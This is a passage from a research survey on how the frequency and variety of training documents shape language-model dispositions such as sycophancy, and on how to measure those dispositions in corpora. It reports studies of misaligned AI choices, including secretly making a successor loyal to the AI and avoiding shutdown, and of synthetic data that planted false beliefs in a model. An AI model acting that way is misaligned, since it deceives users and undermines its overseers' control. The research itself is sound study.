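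Variety also helped Misra and Mahowald's models. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples of the rare construction into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of adjectives, numerals and nouns and the other with a narrow range. Models trained on the varied half gave new instances of the construction higher scores. Varying only the adjectives or only the nouns also raised scores, but varying only the numerals did not. Since both halves had the same number of examples, this is fairly direct evidence that type frequency matters, although the halves may have differed in other ways.

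Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, reach a different answer. They tested how GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns, such as whether "pepulative" becomes "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness". They compared its choices with those of two simpler programs, one that derives rules from known words and one that works by analogy with similar words. Each program ran in two versions, one counting each known word once (type frequency) and the other counting every occurrence of it (token frequency). The table gives the share of invented adjectives on which each program agreed with GPT-J, for the two adjective endings where English usage varies.

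| Program | Adjectives in "-ive" | Adjectives in "-ous" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word counted once | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Rules, all occurrences counted | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| Analogy, each word counted once | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| Analogy, all occurrences counted | 68.8% | 70.3% |

The program that used analogy and counted all occurrences matched GPT-J best. For "pepulative", counting each word once favours "pepulativity", because 88 known adjectives in "-lative" form a noun with "-ity" and only 27 with "-ness". But GPT-J chose "pepulativeness", apparently influenced by a few very common words. In its training data, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people instead generalise from the number of distinct words. The differences in the table are modest, and for "-ive" the best program's lead over rules that count all occurrences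 is not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible. Variety can make a model more likely to extend a pattern to new cases, while the model still tends to treat cases like the very common examples they resemble. A general habit such as agreeing with users probably depends more on variety. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of one flattering reply about a poem, the model can lower its loss by memorizing the reply, and after that the remaining copies teach it little. If it contains 1,000 different flattering replies about poems, tax returns and business plans, memorizing one barely helps with the rest, so the model gains more from learning what they share. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, varied wording similarly let the model use facts outside the original text.

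This is an inference from grammar, word endings and facts, and flattery may work differently. But it is a reason to record how many different situations a set of sycophantic documents covers, as well as the number of documents.

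## Is it easier to fine-tune a style than a fact?

Many people who fine-tune models believe that a few hundred examples are enough to teach a style, but that new facts are hard to add this way. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes a version of this belief as a dominant view. There is good evidence for the belief, but much of that evidence compares one style with hundreds of facts.

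### Where the common view comes from

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Three quarters of these came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. People compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. The model trained on 1,000 examples also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

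Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Their results show that 1,000 examples can be enough to teach a manner of answering. The experiment didn't try to teach any facts, so it doesn't show that facts need more examples.

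In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reported that models could copy ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly ones that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. The style converged quickly:

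| Measure of style | Before fine-tuning | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Factual accuracy, by contrast, fell. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 17 to 10, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

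When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the scores rose to 22 and 27, a result people often leave out. So the choice of data explains at least part of the factual failure. But the models may not have learned new facts. ChatGPT generated the training questions, and practice at giving short answers could have helped the models use facts they already had.

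### New facts are slow to learn and can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which individual facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

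The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but it had become worse at the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

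test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set lowers test accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. One model was fine-tuned on only unknown facts until it had fully learned them. It then correctly answered 56% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, down from 96% at its peak earlier in training.

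This is the main evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't teach facts, since the model learned every new fact within 50 exposures. Small models needed hundreds to learn invented biographies in pretraining. But the fine-tuned model only had to answer the exact questions it had trained on.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They also trained only some parts of a Qwen model and left the rest unchanged, with these results:

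| Parts trained | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 93% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 78% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 96% |

All four versions learned to give short answers in the required format. So a model can learn a format by changing either its attention or its feed-forward layers, but in this experiment it had to change the feed-forward layers to learn new facts. This is fairly good evidence that learning a format differs from learning a fact. It also fits the earlier finding that new facts overwrite old ones in those layers.

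The damage to old facts is avoidable, though. Kaplan and colleagues found that similar names caused most of it. When the new facts were about subjects with random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. With realistic names, penalizing the model for departing from its earlier predictions reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones.

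How often a fact appeared in pretraining also affects what fine-tuning on it does. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of several question sets. Fine-tuning on the better-known half gave test scores 4 to 7 points higher. A small simulation showed a similar gap even though every fact had appeared in pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that when a fact is only weakly stored, a model can lower its loss by ignoring the name in the question and giving a typical answer, such as "actor" for anyone's occupation, and that fine-tuning then makes it more likely to guess. If they are right, the number of documents about particular facts can indirectly influence a disposition.

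### Ten tones and 259 articles

In *From Style to Facts* (2025), Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab argue that the usual contrast between style and facts is misleading. They first reproduced the contrast with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The style test started with 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. A model rewrote the chatbot's side in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. Separate models were then fine-tuned on each tone, using 500 to 700 exchanges. A model for each tone answered the same new prompt, and another model tried to match the ten replies to the ten tones. It matched 96.3% of replies correctly and got all ten right 94.7% of the time. Random matching would get one in ten replies right on average.

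For the fact test, the researchers fine-tuned models on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events in 2024 that happened after the models' training data ended. They then tested the models on questions such as what heat index was recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024. The models answered 11% of these questions correctly.

Zhao and colleagues object that these tests differ in much more than whether they involve style or facts:

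| | Tone test | Wikipedia test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to learn | One tone, about 5 bits | Hundreds of facts |
| Type of content | Emotion and manner | Often dates and statistics |
| Training text | Conversations | Long articles |
| Test | The same kind of conversation | Exam questions |

Five bits are enough to pick one option out of 32. The figure is so low because Gemini could already write sarcastically or formally, so fine-tuning only had to indicate which tone to use. Gemini did not already know the heat index in Iba, so fine-tuning had to teach it that fact.

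Styles and facts are also scored differently. A sarcastic reply passes if the judge can tell it apart from nine replies in other tones, even if the sarcasm is clumsy, while a reply that reports the heat index must give the correct value.

The number of exposures differs even more. Each model made 40 passes through its training data. Every exchange in the tone data demonstrates the tone, so a model had 20,000 to 28,000 exposures to it. A fact that an article states once gets 40. The same thing happens in any dataset where each example shows the style and contains one fact:

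exposures to the style = examples × passes

exposures per fact = (examples × passes) / number of facts

With 600 examples, 40 passes and 300 facts, the model gets 24,000 exposures to the style and 80 to each fact. So even if a model needed the same number of exposures to learn a style or a fact, the style would look far easier to teach.

### Changing one factor at a time

To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned about 700 models and ran six tests on each, for nearly 4,000 experiments in total. They chose real subjects from short Wikipedia articles, such as a species of comb jelly, and invented a similar fictional subject for each. They also wrote personas for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger called Leif. All the facts were invented, even those about real subjects. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. The researchers kept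 only test questions that a model could answer reliably when its prompt contained the information.

The format of the training text made a large difference. Question-answer pairs worked best on almost every test, and articles were among the least effective formats. Models trained on question-answer pairs were even better at filling gaps in Wikipedia-style articles than models trained on such articles. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact learned from the middle of a long text. Models pretrained on a single biography per person had a similar problem. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) also found that models retain new facts better when trained on comprehension tasks than on tasks that map one string of tokens to another.

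Numbers were harder to learn than categories, such as which fossils occur together. Statements about emotions were at least as easy to learn as categories. Wrong numbers usually had the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for why numbers were harder. A number may contain more information, since a model can sometimes guess a category from the context.

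Models were generally more accurate when the test resembled the training data. They had difficulty reasoning in every format, even when they had been trained on worked examples of reasoning that used the facts.

Accuracy also fell, roughly following a power law, as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. It fell even though the training text grew in proportion and training ran for more passes, so each fact had at least as many exposures as before. The number of exposures per fact therefore can't explain the whole difference between styles and facts. Facts also seem to interfere with each other, as they do in pretraining. The evidence on the number of facts is thinner than the rest, because the larger experiments were run only once each, compared with ten times for the small ones.

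Facts about real subjects were no harder for the models to learn than facts about a persona, although people had often assumed that a model learns about its own role more easily than about the outside world. Zhao and colleagues trained the persona models only on role-play conversations, so this comparison covers one format.

### Tests on newer models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's public fine-tuning services in *FineTuneBench* to teach five models recent news and facts about invented people. OpenAI's models learned the training questions almost perfectly, while two versions of Gemini 1.5, an old model that may not have been typical, barely learned them. Across all five models, accuracy on modified questions about new facts averaged 37%.

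This looks inconsistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, in which Gemini reached over 90% accuracy with the best combinations of training and test. The difference may be due to the amount of training. Wu and colleagues used one question per fact and at most 30 passes, while Zhao and colleagues used about 39 questions per fact and 100 passes, or nearly 4,000 exposures per fact. High accuracy after that much training is weaker evidence that facts are easy to teach.

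Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of styles and facts on newer models, but researchers have tested parts of it. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Like Zhao and colleagues, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Llama's average score on questions about recent research papers was 3.2 after training on the papers' text and 5.9 after training on questions and answers about them. The difference was smaller for Qwen3, which scored 4.6 and 5.4. Recall of invented phone numbers fell as the list grew, and fell sooner with fewer added weights. The effects of format and quantity therefore both appear in models other than Gemini.

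Lack of space probably doesn't explain the effect of quantity in Zhao's experiments. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that a typical set of added weights for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 80 million bits after long training. A random birth date takes about 16 bits, so 4,000 facts of that size need only about 64,000 bits. As in pretraining, models seem to have trouble learning facts long before they run out of space.

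Recent work also finds that models struggle to reason with newly learned facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six Qwen and Llama models new biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of them but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two facts together, such as which drug targets the genes found in an embryo. Copying the model's internal representation of the subject from one layer to another raised accuracy on these questions to between 18% and 54%. The models had stored the information, but often not at a layer where they could use it for the next step. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) similarly concludes that varied training text has made it feasible to store new facts, but that getting models to produce them correctly is still hard.

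Enough documents can teach a fact thoroughly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 varied synthetic documents about a single false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model used the cake claim when it wrote code for an oven, and usually defended such claims when another model argued against them. The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity. Variety among the documents mattered, as it did for biographies. These results limit Zhao's finding about articles to small datasets, but 40,000 documents for one claim is far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples for a whole manner of answering. However, Slocum and colleagues tested for more than recall, and their training often had to override what the model had already learned.

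### What is left of the difference

Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching a style and teaching facts are not fundamentally different. Their experiments support much of this. A model can learn a few facts very well from enough questions and answers, so the 11% score mostly reflects the number of facts, the articles and the type of test.

But the persona comparison doesn't compare style and facts fairly. "Leif knows 750 miles of hiking trails" is a fact about Leif, even if the model is playing him. Some of the emotional statements are closer to style, such as that Leif speaks about Yosemite with energy and enthusiasm. However, the tests mostly checked whether a model could use or repeat such statements, not whether it had adopted the tone. A fairer experiment would teach one tone and one fact with the same number of exposures, or 200 tones and 200 facts, each tied to a different name.

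Familiarity is probably the most important remaining difference. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) restate LIMA's hypothesis. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and ask how much access to a pretrained model shortens that program. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, they found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could get strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes.

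These figures are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. Still, 151 kilobytes is about 1.2 million bits, enough to store 75,000 random birth dates. So an assistant's way of working doesn't necessarily take less information to learn than a handful of facts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that superficial changes were enough to make a model's output safer and less toxic, but not to match a fully trained assistant on mathematics or truthfulness. Gekhman and colleagues add that which facts are used in fine-tuning affects how well a model uses what it already knows, so the model learns more than a format.

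An unfamiliar style might be as hard to teach as a list of facts. A publisher's house style, with hundreds of arbitrary rules about hyphens and capitals, would be a good test. Some rules would apply in only a few training examples, and the rules could interfere with each other. All ten tones had appeared in Gemini's pretraining data, probably in a very large number of documents. Gemini therefore needed the 500 to 700 exchanges only to select a tone, and we can't infer from that number how many documents a model needs to learn one from nothing.

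The same caution applies to dispositions. The sycophantic model in Zhao's experiment praised a user's "refined taste" for liking pineapple on pizza. The test showed that the model sounded sycophantic, but not whether it would give up a correct answer when a user disagreed. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples sometimes changes a model's behavior more broadly, but a test of tone can't detect that.

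## How can one measure how often a corpus expresses a disposition?

A program can count the documents that mention Dante and Florence by searching for both names, but sycophancy has no equivalent pair of words to search for. In the first scene of *King Lear*, two daughters flatter their father, a third refuses to, and the king banishes a courtier who objects to the flattery. The scene shows both sycophancy and honesty, and the rest of the play condemns the flatterers, so someone counting sycophantic documents could reasonably include the play or leave it out.

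A disposition is hard to count because a text can describe, quote or condemn it as well as demonstrate it. A disposition also belongs to a speaker, but a corpus is divided into documents, which may have several speakers or no identifiable one. Researchers therefore count something easier, such as words, labels or grammatical forms, and hope that its frequency rises and falls with that of the disposition.

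### Word lists

Tice and colleagues used a word list to train a model on text with little discussion of AI. The list flagged any document that contained one of 221 terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer". It also flagged documents that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word like "dangerous" or "manipulates", anywhere in the text. In total, it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data as related to AI or as showing hostile non-human minds.

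These percentages are a poor guide to how often the corpus shows an AI behaving badly. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which were about misaligned AI or hostile non-human minds. They designed the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% partly reflects how much text they were willing to discard. They also knowingly accepted false alarms, such as a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course and a report on a public meeting about military ethics that mentions a mine-detecting robot. Long documents are also more likely to contain both kinds of word, whatever their topic.

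Word lists also miss relevant text. The developers of two web corpora, C4 and FineWeb, removed pages containing certain sexual or hateful words. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) still classed 0.5% of C4 pages and 0.9% of FineWeb pages as sexually harmful, compared with 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl, a much less filtered collection. The remaining content was often subtler than pornography, such as racy descriptions of people. A word list for sycophancy would probably miss even more.

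### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can use the whole text instead of fixed terms. Minder and colleagues used an existing classifier, SafeLM, to score documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and treated scores of 3 or more as harmful. Harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens in their training corpus and 4.7% of documents after removing duplicates.

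They then had Claude Opus 4.6 score samples of the flagged documents again:

| SafeLM score | Share of all documents | Given the same score or higher by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Claude rated 61% of the documents that SafeLM had labelled severe as benign. SafeLM's typical mistakes included domain registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets for chemicals. If Claude's scores are right, between about 0.5% and 1.8% of all documents are both flagged and harmful. The range is wide because a document moved down from 5 might still deserve a 3. The estimate excludes any harmful documents that SafeLM scored below 3, which the audit didn't check.

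The low accuracy barely affected the experiment, because Minder and colleagues were choosing documents to annotate and a false alarm only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless page. But a filter designed to miss few relevant documents tends to overcount. Neither the 5.5% nor the 9.30% is a count of dispositions or a good estimate of how common anything is.

### Asking a language model to judge

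A language model can follow written instructions to distinguish text that discusses something from text that promotes it. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to label 3 million web pages. For example, a history of riots would count as discussing violence, and a page endorsing terrorism as promoting it.

| Corpus | Promotes any harm | Discusses any harm | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence |
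|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

In FineWeb, pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by about 12 to 1. A method that counted both kinds of page together would mostly count news and history.

Language models still have difficulty judging pages that quote other people's views. In a test on 491 pages labelled by experts, 87% of the pages that GPT-4o classed as promoting harm did so, and it found 79% of all such pages. For hate and violence, the figures were 73% and 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute the difference to pages that report someone else's hateful statements without endorsing them, where the judge has to work out whose attitude the page expresses. A judge looking for sycophancy would have the same problem with *King Lear*, which depicts flattery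 without endorsing it.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a census of a disposition, in this case political leaning. The study drew random samples from the training data of three open models, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties. In Dolma 3, the pretraining data of Olmo 3, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. In the Pile, 4.46% leaned left and 1.75% leaned right.

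With about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, chance variation in the sample shifts these percentages by only about 0.05 points. Errors by the judges matter much more. In a test on news articles, they found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. People also disagree. When two annotators labelled 200 documents, their agreement ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on financial policy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They might well disagree as much about how to distinguish flattery from courtesy.

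Ceron and colleagues also compared the opinions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. However, the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well. This makes the 0.88 correlation weaker evidence that each model got its opinions from its own data.

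### Linguistic markers

Another approach is to count features of a text's grammar and vocabulary, regardless of its subject. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued training Llama-3-8B separately on 11 mixtures of text, such as legal cases or mathematics, using the same number of tokens from each source. They gave each model a personality questionnaire and measured five features in a 200,000-token sample of each mixture. They expected each feature to influence a particular trait. The correlations below are calculated from their figures for the 11 models.

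| Feature of the training text | Trait it was expected to raise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | −0.32 |
| Different words as a share of all words | Openness | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | 0.34 |
| Variation in sentiment between sentences | Neuroticism | −0.32 |
| "I", "we" and "you" relative to "he", "it" and "they" | Agreeableness | 0.09 |

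With only 11 models, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance. None of the five correlations comes close, and two are clearly in the wrong direction. The mathematical text had about twice as many commands as any other mixture, because textbooks and exercises contain instructions to solve and calculate, but its model was less extraverted than the original Llama. The mixture of old books and Wikipedia had the most varied vocabulary, but its model was among the least open.

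Wang and colleagues explain these exceptions by combining features. For instance, they suggest that the "we" of mathematical writing made that model agreeable instead of extraverted. But with five features and 11 models, it is easy to find a combination that fits. The figures don't support their conclusion that the features cause the traits.

The problem may lie as much in the questionnaire as in the features. All the scores fell between 2.75 and 3.46 on a five-point scale, so the models may hardly have differed in personality, or the test may not have detected the differences. Grammatical features are easy to define and count, which makes them useful for describing register. However, a count of commands doesn't distinguish a bully's orders from the instructions in a recipe.

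### Projecting documents onto persona vectors

Persona vectors make it possible to score a text by the activations it produces in a model. To make them, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had a model write passages under prompts that brought out a trait and prompts that suppressed it. Another model discarded passages that were incoherent or didn't express the intended persona. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

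v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

To score a new document, one runs a model on it, averages the activations over its tokens to get h, and measures how far h lies in the direction of v:

score = (h · v) / |v|

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) applied this method to messages between AI agents. It scored each message on 240 traits, using vectors made as in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default personality of AI assistants. Researchers could score the documents in a corpus the same way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that others have already used persona vectors to filter unsafe training data.

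The method gives each document a score, so counting documents requires a cut-off, and a single fawning paragraph may barely change a long document's average. The vector also depends on which form of the trait the model wrote. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the sycophantic passages rarely offered emotional validation and more often accepted a false premise or avoided raising a problem. A vector made from them might therefore give a low score to a text that mainly soothes the reader. Vectors made from descriptions, dialogues and stories also captured somewhat different aspects of a trait, although each could steer the model in all three formats.

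A useful test would be whether the courtier's objection in *King Lear* scores lower than the daughters' flattery. If both score highly, the vector is partly detecting flattery as a topic.

### When the trait is rare

A method can be right about nearly every document and still give a bad count. Suppose that one document in 1,000 expresses a trait. A judge correctly flags 90% of those documents (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). In a million documents:

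| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 1,000 | 900 |
| Without the trait | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The judge flags 1.09% of the corpus, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%, and only 8% of the flagged documents have the trait. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that even if a judge wrongly flagged only 0.1% of documents without the trait, about half of its flags would be wrong.

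If the error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. The flagged share p is made up of correct and incorrect flags:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate. Solving for it gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

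In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which gives the correct 0.1%. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity changes the answer a lot.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 90% | 98.95% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 99.05% | 0.16% |
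| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.11% |

An error of a tenth of a point in the assumed specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, whereas a 10-point error in sensitivity hardly changes it. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, concludes that at a rate of about one case in 1,000, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as with a judge that does little better than chance.

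The error rates also have to come from the same kind of text as the count. In the news test by Ceron and colleagues, the judges wrongly labelled as left-leaning about 8% of the articles that were not. Correcting the 3.84% of Dolma 3 documents they labelled left-leaning for that error rate gives an impossible true rate of about −8%. News contains a lot of politics, which makes it much harder to classify than a random web page. The judges must therefore produce far fewer false positives on Dolma 3, but the number can't be determined from the news test.

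Measuring specificity accurately enough takes a great deal of labelling. To know it to within a tenth of a point, with 95% confidence, someone would have to label about 38,000 documents without the trait. Simply counting the trait in a random sample of that size would give about 0.1%, plus or minus 0.03 points, which is a better estimate than the correction provides. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that starts from such a hand count:

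estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the hand-labelled sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate is essentially the hand count.

Checking only the flagged documents takes even less work. In the example, labelling 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged documents would show that about 8% have the trait. Flagged documents with the trait would therefore make up 0.09% of the corpus, plus or minus 0.02 percentage points. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out cases the judge missed, but for a rare trait, a reliable minimum is often more useful than an unreliable estimate of the total.

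### All text, or only speakers who resemble an assistant?

Even a perfect count might be of the wrong thing. Most of the speakers in a corpus are not much like an AI assistant, and a model could learn that courtiers flatter kings without flattering anyone itself. Suppose that two corpora each contain a million documents:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in which anyone agrees with a false claim to please someone | 10,000 | 2,000 |
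| Overall rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Documents in which an assistant-like speaker hears a false claim | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, documents in which the speaker agrees to please | 100 | 700 |
| Conditional rate | 10% | 70% |

Corpus A has five times corpus B's overall rate of sycophancy, but B has seven times A's conditional rate, which counts only occasions when an assistant-like speaker could have been sycophantic.

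The conditional rate better fits how models are trained. A model learns to predict what comes next in a particular context, so what assistants say should affect its predictions for an assistant more than what courtiers say. Minder and colleagues relied on this when they inserted reflections into their corpus. A reflection followed every occurrence of a special marker for the assistant, so the conditional rate was close to 100%, even though reflections were a tiny part of the corpus.

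Tice and colleagues tested their models on questions for which they had generated no documents. Telling their ordinary model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of misaligned choices from 29% to 39%. The same prompt raised the rate only from 25% to 26% in the model trained without most text about AI. The text about AI apparently affected behaviour most when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

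It is less clear which speakers resemble an assistant. The narrowest definition includes only AI systems, but a model might also draw on librarians, customer-service staff and people who answer questions on forums. Minder and colleagues describe a common hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. On that view, the best predictor would be a weighted average:

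expected rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is how often one kind of speaker shows the trait when the occasion arises, and each w is how much the model draws on that kind of speaker when it acts as an assistant. The overall rate instead weights speakers by how much they wrote. Researchers can estimate the r values with a judge, but nobody has a good way to measure the weights. They could score documents along the direction that *The Assistant Axis* associates with the default assistant, and give more weight to those with high scores. But that direction comes from models that have already learned to be assistants, so it may not show which speakers shaped those models.

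Conditional rates have a practical advantage, because a trait that is rare in the whole corpus may be common where it has a chance to appear. If assistant-like speakers give in to false claims 30% of the time, the judge from the earlier example would flag 27.7% of the relevant documents, and 97% of its flags would be correct. The relevant documents are still hard to find, because they are rare and a classifier will make mistakes in selecting them.

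The political audit shows how much the two kinds of rate can differ. Only about 2.5% of the post-training documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled took a political side, compared with 5.4% of pretraining documents. Among the post-training documents that took a side, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The ratio was at most 2.6 to 1 in any pretraining corpus. In post-training data, unlike pretraining data, the speaker is also usually an assistant.

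These data can't show which rate better predicts a model's opinions, since every dataset leans the same way. A direct test would be to train one model on text in which people flatter each other and assistants are blunt, and another on text in which people are blunt and assistants flatter.

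## Does a disposition grow stronger as more documents express it?

The most direct test is to train a model on a corpus with added documents that show a disposition, then measure the result. Tice and colleagues did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the ordinary data, and another had data filtered with a word list to remove most text about AI. The other two had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well for one model and badly for the other.

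The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misaligned actions would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

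| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents on misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |

The documents on well-behaved AI worked about as well on questions they did not cover as on those they did, so the model had not just memorized an answer for each scenario. But the two sets of questions were fairly similar, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both in the same format and about similar risks. On a general personality test, scores for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness barely changed.

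The filtered model gives the best evidence about natural text. Removing about 9% of the documents cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions and 18 on the second, so ordinary writing about AI contributes to this disposition. The filtered model still made the aligned choice 69% of the time on the first set, where random choices would give 50%. It had seen little text about AI, so it presumably learned much of this tendency from text about people.

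### Why equal doses had unequal effects

The two sets of synthetic documents were almost the same size, with over 7 million documents each. But on the matched questions, training on one set lowered misaligned choices by 36 points, and training on the other raised them by only 6.

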